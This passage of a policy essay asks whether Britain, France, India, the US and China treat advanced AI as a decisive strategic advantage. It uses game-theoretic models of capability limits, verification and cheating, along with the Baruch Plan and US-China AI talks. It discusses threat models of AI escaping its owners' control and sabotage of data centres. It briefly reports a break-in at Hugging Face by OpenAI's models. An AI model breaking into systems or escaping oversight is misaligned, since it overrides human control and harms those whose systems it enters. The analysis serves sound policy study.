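These statements mainly express a fear of losing control of AI. Burnham did not name a country that might build self-improving AI first, or describe what it could do to Britain. He proposed to open the institute's expertise to other governments, which would be odd if he thought one of them was about to win. The part of the compact about bad actors does concern hostile users, and Burnham had a recent example in a cyberattack that had forced services at Britain's welfare ministry offline the week before. He said AI tools had probably helped the attackers. An attack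 on welfare payments is serious, but far less so than domination by another state. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that the MP who raised the subject asked about adversaries' new tools as well as loss of control.

Burnham's speech still bears on the belief in a decisive lead, because he now takes seriously the self-improvement on which the dominance doctrine relies. Under that doctrine, self-improvement gives the leading country a lasting lead, but Burnham concluded that this country might not control what it had built. He could fear both a lasting lead and a loss of control, since a self-improving AI might obey its owner for a while and then stop. But the fear he stated was loss of control, which would apply equally if the laboratory were British.

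The four guardrails deal with oversight, disclosure and checking, and none of them limits capability. A company could meet all four with a model of any power, as long as people could still control it. But the institute doubts that current safety methods would control much more capable systems. If governments took both statements literally, nobody could build such systems until someone found better methods. Burnham did not draw that conclusion in public.

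The speech is the strongest British evidence on the fifth test, which is whether a state treats capability limits as a first-order question. The prime minister created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The latest budget also set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is more than the armed forces will spend over four years on programmes labelled as AI, though much of the £500 million has little to do with frontier models.

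Britain does less well on the other tests. Kendall's £500 million fund invests in start-ups, and Britain has no state-run frontier AI project. It controls few supplies that a foreign laboratory could not buy elsewhere, so there is little it could withhold from a rival.

Britain also depends on cooperation from others. In September Burnham announced plans for an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026). Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global standards, hours after Donald Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". The institute needs companies' cooperation too. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial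 Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A state that thought such a model might confer a decisive strategic advantage would find it hard to accept that a foreign company could withhold it.

### France and the fear of falling behind

French leaders have long disliked relying on the United States for their security, so an American lead in AI should worry France more than Britain. France tested its own atomic bomb in 1960, left NATO's military command in 1966 and rejoined only in 2009. It still builds its own warheads, missiles and submarines, while Britain takes its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

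Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, announced a new defence AI agency in March 2024 and warned that the army would either establish itself in AI or fall behind. He also compared the leap in AI to the one brought by the atom, which changed how countries fight wars and, above all, how they avoid them.

A French minister who compares AI with the atom may mean that France must have its own AI, even if it comes late. France was the fourth country to get the bomb, fifteen years after Hiroshima, and still got the security it wanted from it. Someone who held the dominance doctrine would consider a fifteen-year delay a defeat, so the comparison may not express a belief that AI is a decisive weapon.

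The agency, known as AMIAD, began work in May 2024 under Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer who had worked at Google. It has about €300 million a year, or 0.6 per cent of the 2025 defence budget, and planned to employ around 300 people. Its staff build tools that the armed forces can use soon. Its projects include a chatbot for the ministry's employees, software that helps sonar operators recognise ships and submarines by their sound, and Pendragon, which is meant to give the army a combat unit of robots.

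AMIAD controls a supercomputer called Asgard, at Mont-Valérien outside Paris. (It is unrelated to the British Army's targeting project of the same name.) The French ministry describes Asgard as the most powerful classified machine for AI in Europe. It is not connected to the internet, and French citizens with security clearance maintain it, so the armed forces and defence companies can train models on secret data without sending it to a foreign cloud.

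France has done on a small scale what the Pentagon wants to do with its $46 billion. It can use Asgard to adapt models to military work, but the machine is far too small for France to compete with the largest American laboratories. The ministry bought it from the telecoms company Orange and the American manufacturer HPE, passing over the French company Atos, and its processors are also American. French officials were willing to buy foreign hardware as long as nobody abroad could read the data or turn off the machine.

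That is usually what French leaders mean by sovereignty in AI. It also explains why the ministry signed an agreement with the Paris company Mistral at the end of 2025 that lets the armed forces use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral is the strongest European developer of language models. The state has supported the company with contracts and public investment, but has not taken it over or given it money on the scale that American companies spend.

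Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in France, more than twice the country's annual defence budget. He expected most of the money to come from private investors. Much of it was for data centres, and much came from foreign funds. He told the summit that Europe had to accelerate to get back into the race. The organisers called the event the "AI Action Summit", whereas the first summit in the series had been about AI safety. As host, Macron could have made limits on powerful AI the main subject, but he chose investment and adoption, which suggests that limiting AI capabilities was not one of his main concerns in early 2025.

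French nuclear plans are also expensive and long-term. In March 2024 workers at Cherbourg cut the first steel for a new class of missile submarine, due in service from about 2035 and expected to sail until around 2090. In March 2026 Macron ordered more warheads and ended the practice of publishing the total. He cited threats from Russia and other powers and the need to protect Europe as American support became less certain. More warheads could help if better sensors made some French weapons easier to destroy, but not against an opponent that could find every submarine.

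France meets few of the five tests. It funds some computing of its own but no frontier project. It is adding to the forces that a decisive AI would defeat, and no public document describes what it would do if an American or Chinese laboratory reached superintelligence first. Lecornu's fear of falling behind was sincere, and it led France to set up an agency and a supercomputer. But he was worried that the army might be outclassed, as happens to countries that adopt new weapons late.

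### India between China and Pakistan

India has more reason than Britain or France to fear a Chinese lead in AI. Its army fought Chinese troops in the Himalayas in 2020 and lost twenty soldiers. China also supplies about four-fifths of the weapons imported by Pakistan, India's other nuclear-armed rival. India has no treaty ally that would defend it with nuclear weapons, so it can't assume that an American lead in AI would protect it from China.

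At a military AI exhibition in July 2022, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Singh replied that India had no wish to rule the world, but needed enough AI of its own that no other country could think of ruling India. He then launched 75 products, including tools for surveillance, translation and maintenance, which would be useful to an army but wouldn't protect India from a superintelligence.

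The ministry had set up a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency in 2019, on the advice of a committee led by the chairman of the Tata group. The agency gets only ₹1 billion a year. By comparison, India agreed in April 2025 to buy 26 Rafale fighters for its navy for about ₹630 billion. The research organisation that develops Indian weapons, state companies and the three services also pay for AI from their own budgets, so total spending is higher. But even twenty times the agency's budget would be only about 0.3 per cent of the defence budget.

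Each of India's armed services has its own AI roadmap. After the fighting with Pakistan in 2025, the army planned to extend its use of AI to drone swarms, intelligence analysis and war games by 2026–27. In September 2025 the defence ministry published a longer roadmap to tell industry what the forces expect to need over the next fifteen years. It includes AI-guided attack drones and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, which would take well over a decade to build and might serve for fifty years. Planning for such a carrier suggests that the ministry does not expect AI to settle the next war.

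India's fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 gave Indian officers experience of AI in battle against another nuclear power. It began on 7 May, when India attacked what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan after gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir, and ended with a ceasefire on 10 May. An Indian general later said the army had used more than twenty software applications. Some combined reports from different sensors into one picture, some identified Pakistani units by their radio and radar signals, and others forecast the weather for long-range fire. Officials also praised Akashteer, a network that links air-defence radars and guns and helps assign incoming drones to the right weapon. They say it uses AI, although automatic links between radars and guns are much older than modern AI.

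These tools probably helped, but they did not decide the fighting. India's most senior military officer acknowledged that Pakistan had shot down some Indian fighters in the opening battle, and Pakistan credited its Chinese-made aircraft and long-range missiles. India then changed its tactics and struck Pakistani air bases with missiles. The four days of fighting gave Indian officers good reason to want better networks, more drones and longer-range missiles, but very little evidence that the side with better AI wins outright.

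India's civilian AI programme is larger. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years to subsidise computing power, datasets, start-ups and Indian language models. By early 2026 the mission offered researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI processors at low prices, though the data centres in a single Chinese province, Guizhou, probably have more capacity. The government had also struggled to spend the money, and its February 2026 budget gave the mission ₹10 billion for the year, half the previous year's allocation.

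Halving the allocation seems to reflect slow administration and an official view that the largest models are a poor investment, more than alarm about the frontier. The finance ministry's Economic Survey of January 2026 recommended smaller models for particular uses over an expensive attempt to match the leading laboratories. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of the mission, argued at Davos that models far smaller than the largest can do 95 per cent of the work. Indian officials have a motive for saying that the country doesn't need the frontier, because it can't afford it, but their budgets have been consistent with that view.

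In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris summit. Narendra Modi presented five principles for AI, one of which was national sovereignty. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt largely with access to AI and its benefits. India had wanted the summit to represent poorer countries. The same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Membership may protect India from new limits on its access to chips, like those the Biden administration had planned under its AI Diffusion Rule.

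India therefore shows little sign, on any of the five tests, of believing that advanced AI confers a decisive strategic advantage. It does not fund any frontier laboratory on a competitive scale, and it controls few AI inputs that it could withhold. Modi has not made capability limits a main issue, and India has signed fewer declarations on military AI than Britain or France.

India's preparations against China are mostly nuclear and conventional. In March 2024 it tested a missile that carries several warheads and can reach all of China, and that August it commissioned its second missile submarine. India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, so it needs weapons that can survive an attack, and submarines are a sensible investment if it expects them to stay hidden.

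### Disbelief, poverty or reliance on others

Lack of money explains why none of the three has built a rival to OpenAI. Amazon's planned investment for 2026 is more than twice Britain's defence budget for the year, and well over twice India's. Even if all three governments had firmly believed in a decisive advantage, they could not have afforded to reach the frontier. The first test, whether a state funds or controls frontier development, is therefore less informative about them than about the United States or China.

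Other precautions are much cheaper. A few hundred specialists could study what a rival might do with superintelligence. All three governments could also use diplomacy to press for capability limits, and a country that expects to lose a race should be the most eager to stop it. Britain has done something close to both since 2023, although it has said it acted out of fear of losing control of AI. France and India each hosted a summit on AI and used it mainly to promote investment and wider access. All three also found the money to raise their defence budgets and order new submarines or fighters.

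Reliance on an ally could explain Britain's conduct even if its leaders believed in a decisive advantage. If they expected the United States to win, it would make sense to stay close to Washington, gain early access to American models and learn as much as possible about them. Britain does all three. But it has shared intelligence and nuclear technology with the United States since long before AI was a concern, so habit would also explain this conduct. Leaders who expected American supremacy and trusted the United States would also have less reason to spend an extra £20 billion on British nuclear submarines.

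This explanation fits France poorly, because France has spent sixty years trying not to depend on the United States for its survival. It fits India even less well, because India buys weapons from Russia, France, Israel and the United States so that none of them can control it.

A decisive strategic advantage would defeat nuclear retaliation too, so relying on nuclear weapons is a form of disbelief in that advantage, although it is sometimes presented as an alternative to disbelief. A government that trusts its arsenal to protect it from the leader in AI must think either that AI will not confer such an advantage or that the danger is too distant to affect today's orders. France and India appear to trust their arsenals in this way, as does the British defence ministry, even though the prime minister now worries about AI systems that nobody controls.

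Some of these governments may never have considered whether advanced AI would confer a decisive advantage. There is little public sign that officials in Paris or Delhi have examined the claim and rejected it. Planners may have ordered submarines for the 2080s because navies have always replaced their submarines, without asking what AI could do by then. Britain is the most likely of the three to have asked, since it has an institute that studies frontier models and a military project for transformational AI. India has published less about a Chinese lead in AI than Britain or France, though it has the most to fear from one.

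## How the belief changes a state's willingness to accept limits

If Indian planners came to believe that a Chinese lead in AI would be decisive, they would have more reason both to want a limit on Chinese AI and to fear that China would secretly break it. Taking advanced AI seriously therefore does not by itself make a government willing to accept limits.

Suppose a government believes that a lead in AI is decisive. If it keeps to a capability limit while a rival secretly breaks it, the government may lose its independence for good. Discovering the cheating a year later would be too late, because the rival's lead would already be too large. So the government needs to detect cheating early, by counting chips and sending inspectors into data centres. The government would also gain enormously from cheating, and its rival knows that. JD Vance reasoned along these lines when he doubted that America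 could pause, since China might not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive lead, wrote in 2024 that hopes for a treaty on safety seemed "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*).

A government that thinks AI improves armed forces incrementally can tolerate some cheating, because it expects to catch up. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a good precedent. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary, and it accepted a treaty with no inspections. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a huge scale, but American nuclear deterrence survived. It is hard to get such a government to negotiate at all, because a capability limit would slow its economic growth and deny it better equipment, while protecting it from a danger it doesn't expect. It might more readily accept a use limit,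 such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, because it would give up little.

A government that fears losing control of AI benefits from limits no matter who is ahead, since a breakthrough in its own laboratories would threaten it too. It still has to worry that a rival will cheat, but it has less reason to cheat itself. Andy Burnham's warning and the *Qiushi* article of November 2026 both express this fear. A government can have this fear and also believe that a lead is decisive. Whether it accepts limits then depends on how strongly it holds each belief.

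### An illustration with invented numbers

Two equally capable states must choose between racing to build more powerful AI and accepting a limit. If they race, each loses 20 units and neither gains on the other. If they accept the limit, each avoids that loss but runs a 10 per cent risk that the other cheats undetected and gets ahead. The honest state then loses 1,000 units if the lead is decisive and nothing otherwise.

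If *p* is the perceived chance that a lead is decisive, the expected loss from accepting the limit is 0.10 × *p* × 1,000, or 100*p*. The loss from racing is 20, so the limit is worth accepting only if *p* is below 20 per cent.

If racing also carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster, such as both states losing control of their AI, and that disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from racing rises by 50, to 70. The limit is then worth accepting if *p* is below 70 per cent. The table shows how this threshold also depends on verification.

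| Chance of undetected cheating | Accept if *p* is below (no fear of disaster) | Accept if *p* is below (5% chance of disaster) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 35% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | any value of *p* |
| 2% | 100% | any value of *p* |

Better verification and greater fear of disaster can therefore substitute for each other. A state that was certain a lead would be decisive and faced a 10 per cent risk of undetected cheating would still accept the limit if it believed the chance of disaster was above 8 per cent.

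The example leaves out a great deal. It counts no benefits from AI development, though a government that thinks of AI as a new electricity expects them. If AI brought each state benefits worth 30, racing would leave it 10 better off, and it would not want any limit unless it feared disaster. The example also ignores the chance that a secret project causes the disaster. If that chance is also 5 per cent, the threshold falls from 70 to 65 per cent.

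The assumption that equal racers gain nothing on each other matters even more. Suppose instead that a decisive race has one winner, chosen at random. The result stays the same only if the winner values world domination at 1,000. A state that cares mainly about its own survival might value it at 800, and would then prefer the limit at every value of *p*.

### The temptation to cheat

The example's most important omission is each state's temptation to cheat. It assumes that the other state cheats undetected 10 per cent of the time whatever that state believes, but a state that expects more from a lead has more reason to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that choice. In the paper's main example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that secretly advances without being caught gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival resumes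 development and both fall back to 1.0. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 32 per cent, so even fairly poor monitoring can deter it.

The required chance of detection depends on how much each state thinks strategic control is worth. Doubling that value in Gan's formulas raises the required chance to 50 per cent. Halving it removes the incentive to cheat, because a successful cheat then does no better than a state that complies. A government that believes more strongly in a decisive advantage therefore needs more intrusive inspection of its rival, and would normally have to accept the same inspection itself.

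Inspectors also have to detect cheating before the cheater pulls ahead, and they have less time to do so the longer a pause lasts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. The states have to pay for more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would stay worthwhile for almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start.

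Rivals of equal capability have even less time. In the same model, they can sustain a pause only if a cheater would need a lead of roughly seven months or more to gain a decisive advantage. A government that agreed with Aschenbrenner that "mere months" could be enough might find no practical agreement acceptable. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the figures are not forecasts, but they show why a state's belief about how long a lead must be to become decisive matters as much as its belief that a decisive lead is possible.

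The terms of an agreement can reduce the temptation to defect. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is most stable when defecting first adds as little as possible to a state's chance of winning. By that standard, a pause that leaves enormous data centres ready to resume work is fragile.

### Does the belief make racing self-defeating?

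In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that anyone who believes this should expect a race to end badly, for three reasons.

The first risk is war, since a rival might attack before the leader finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which would be hard with huge data centres and many employees. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could win, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety.

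The second is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped. A decisive lead also requires a sudden leap, which would leave little time to develop ways to control the system.

The third is the concentration of power at home. The few people in charge of such an AI could use it to overthrow their own government, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end democracy in the United States.

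In the illustration, raising *p* should also raise the expected chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification can be far from perfect and still support restraint.

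But 0 is a surprisingly mild payoff for a state that holds back alone and loses its independence. If that payoff is minus 100 instead, a state needs to be about 93 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a payoff of 1 is also far too high for a race that might end in nuclear war, and if a race is nearly as bad as domination, the required confidence falls again. The argument therefore depends on how the danger of racing compares with the danger of losing, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also concede that a state might rationally race if it expected to control its own AI and thought that holding back would let a rival build one.

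*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. It treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one, as many politicians probably do. But its formula for national security is only a state's own capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's. A state that cares only about that difference will always race, so the formula assumes much of the paper's conclusion.

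*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to determine which game best describes the AI race between states. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much more the winner gains than the loser. If two equal rivals expect the winner to take everything, a mutual pause is stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's payoff, that threshold falls to about 0.8, so a weaker belief in decisive leads makes a pause easier to sustain. Pausing alone while a rival races is much harder to justify. In the winner-takes-all case, the harm from losing control would have to be nearly nine times the value of victory.

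In their model, a clear leader may also pause out of fear while the state behind it races on because it sees a chance to overtake. This counts against Katzke and Futerman's assumption that both states face the same choice. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence comes mostly from polls, scientists' statements and the safety institutes that governments have set up. Setting up a safety institute is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so it is weak evidence of how much a government would give up.

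Limits would also be hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could control military AI in general, because inspectors cannot easily tell it from civilian AI and might learn other secrets while checking. They were more hopeful about superintelligence, which they expected states to pursue in distinct projects that were not yet part of the economy. That expectation was more plausible in December 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to businesses and armies. Inspectors would therefore have to enter facilities that serve ordinary customers.

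### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how the strong belief could produce restraint without much trust. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than accept the rival's dominance. The state might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If every major power knows that its rivals would do this, none should gain by rushing to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

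The threat of sabotage is somewhat credible because frontier AI depends on large, visible data centres, and security at most laboratories is poor. But Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves in small steps and nobody knows which step justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Sabotage might also fail, or a company might rebuild elsewhere, and the attacker would risk a much larger war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation.

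*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that states can set the limit at fully automated AI research. It cites projections that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. A rival would still have to judge when the research had become fully automated. MiniMax says that AI already writes most of its new code, and no obvious event marks when a laboratory like this becomes fully automated.

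RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise another problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push a determined rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defences. This is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a race, but it doesn't show that states would stop one.

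The proposal also depends on the belief it is meant to manage, that advanced AI confers a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that governments must already believe in MAIM for it to work. A government that thinks AI offers only incremental advantages would not risk war over a rival's data centre, and might not take a threat against its own seriously. Neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have threatened to attack a data centre to stop superintelligence. Donald Trump's June 2026 memorandum instead calls for high-security computing centres, which would be harder to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) predicts that the arrangement would be stable only while states can both see into and disrupt one another's projects, and rates its risk of war as high.

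Sabotage could help to enforce a treaty, but only against cheating that a state has already found, so it would not reduce the 10 per cent risk of undetected cheating in the illustration. Another approach is to reduce what a state loses if its rival cheats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient and able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course AGI takes. If such measures cut that loss from 1,000 to 500, the threshold for accepting a limit without any fear of disaster would double from 20 to 40 per cent. A state can also take many of these measures without a rival's permission.

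### If decisive leads are hard to obtain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the belief itself, doubting that any single step in AI would give a state power over a rival one step behind. If AI progress were divided into levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A lead would have to grow very large to become decisive, while rivals did everything they could to shrink it, such as stealing the model, training their own on its outputs or attacking the data centre.

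Automated research could still turn a few months' lead into a lead of many levels before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a state has no decisive advantage if its AI doesn't obey it. That risk makes a lasting national advantage less likely, but it is little comfort to the rival, which may face an uncontrolled superintelligence instead. They also acknowledge that companies may learn to protect their models, perhaps with AI's help, and describe none of their reasons as conclusive.

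Even if they are right, doubt about decisive leads does not by itself make restraint the better choice. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Because they doubt that a lead would be decisive, they lower the value of racing alone to 3, which removes the reason to cheat but leaves the two options equal. Restraint becomes clearly better only when they raise its value to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Similarly, a government with the incremental belief has little to fear from a limit but needs some other reason to want one.

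A government's private doubts also do not reassure its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state that races may convince others that they must race too. American talk of a "decisive and enduring" advantage may be little more than habit, but a Chinese official who takes it literally will put *p* higher and demand more verification. China may then refuse a limit because of a belief that the US government doesn't hold.

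### What happened to the Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946. Both governments thought the atomic bomb extremely important, and both said they wanted international control of it. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Under it, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

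Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and discuss control afterwards. Moscow also insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not succeed without Soviet agreement.

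American officials did not think their atomic bombs already gave them a decisive advantage. The United States had only about nine in mid-1946, and its planners doubted that so few could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. But officials expected the bomb to matter more as the stockpile grew, and they feared giving it up while another country secretly built one. Harry Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

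Joseph Stalin told a British journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. His actions are better evidence of what he believed. Within weeks of Hiroshima, he had put Lavrenty Beria, the former head of his secret police, in charge of an urgent programme to build a Soviet bomb, even though the war had left the country in ruins. He may not have thought that a few American bombs could defeat him, but he would not accept a lasting American monopoly.

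This shared belief in the bomb's importance made agreement harder because each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project. Inspection was also more dangerous for the Soviet Union, since foreigners looking for uranium plants would have learned much about its industry and defences. Even if the American bombs were gone, American scientists would still have known how to make more.

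The United States and the Soviet Union were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe when they negotiated over the Baruch Plan, and Stalin might have rejected any plan that let inspectors in. Dean Acheson, who had helped write the proposal that Baruch built on, thought the demand to give up the veto would doom the plan. Given these other obstacles, its failure doesn't prove that a belief in decisive weapons rules out agreement, though it does show that two governments can agree about how much a weapon matters and still refuse each other's terms.

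Neither Truman's government nor Stalin's had much fear that the bomb would escape its owner's control. The same fear about AI would give Washington and Beijing a reason to limit their own systems. Unlike Truman and Stalin, they could also agree to limits before any state has an AI that would give it a decisive advantage, so no state would have to surrender one.

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, each had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, so a few hidden missiles would not have let either side win. Each could count most of the other's launchers by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show what kind of AI its computers are training.

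## Limits in practice: the US-China talks and the UN votes

The American and Chinese governments have agreed that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The US government says they have also agreed that people must be involved in major military actions. Both commitments are use limits, and neither government has publicly proposed a capability limit to the other. Diplomats at the United Nations have argued far more about weapons than about how powerful AI may become.

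### The Lima statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping decided to open a government dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials held the only round of talks in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

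The two presidents got further at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment in much the same words.

Neither side gave up much by making the promise. The Pentagon had already said in 2022 that it would keep a person in the loop for nuclear decisions, and no government has shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. But China had not made such a promise to the United States before, so Washington did gain something.

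Mennesson and Harjani (2025) point out in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* that the statement isn't a treaty and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI can still help to detect an attack, plan a response and pass on orders. If software misread a routine rocket launch as incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond believed the warning and retaliated, the strike would comply with the Lima statement because the president made the decision. Officials in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were especially worried about this kind of accident.

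The statement also doesn't restrict the capabilities that would give a state a decisive strategic advantage. A state could build AI that tracked every enemy submarine and still keep its promise, as long as only a person could order a nuclear launch. A government could therefore accept the statement whether it thought AI was decisive, important or incremental.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In October 2025, Mennesson and Harjani thought Trump and Xi were unlikely to build on the Lima statement soon.

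### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing for a summit on 14 and 15 May 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports that it produced few major new deals and left the strategic competition unchanged. Four days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

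Officials planned the talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks were to cover the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. As evidence, they cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. This explanation flattered a Chinese audience. It also implies that the AI race is a contest for partners and users, which no single breakthrough would decide.

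The two delegations discussed AI on the weekend before Xi arrived, during their regular consultations on trade (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part for the United States, and the commerce ministry's senior trade negotiators represented China. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the economic consultation mechanism.

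The choice of negotiators suggests that both governments were treating AI partly as an economic question. If either had thought the talks concerned its survival as an independent power, it would probably have wanted its defence and intelligence chiefs to lead them. But Bessent is also Trump's main negotiator with China, and Trump may have sent him because he trusts him.

After the summit of 23 to 25 September, each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passages on AI from both. They are nearly identical, so officials had probably negotiated the wording. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that its next exchange would take place "by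 November 2026". The Chinese version called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and scheduled the next exchange "in November 2026".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists no such agreement among the eight outcomes and uses the term AI throughout. Trump's new name covers all AI, so what the US calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could deal only with chatbots and never discuss AI far more capable than people. The dialogue is seventh on Xinhua's list, followed by the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. Xinhua also reported that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

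Some people compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, to avoid misunderstandings. The comparison is apt in one respect its supporters may not intend, since the hotline limited no weapons and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for another two decades.

Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. If something like the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models happened again, an early warning would help China protect its systems, but it would also show Beijing what the newest American models could do. A government that feared losing control of AI would have good reason to send the warning, while one that thought a lead was decisive would hesitate because it might be helping its rival catch up. Without agreed thresholds,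 each government can decide case by case, so agreeing to the channel reveals little about what either believes.

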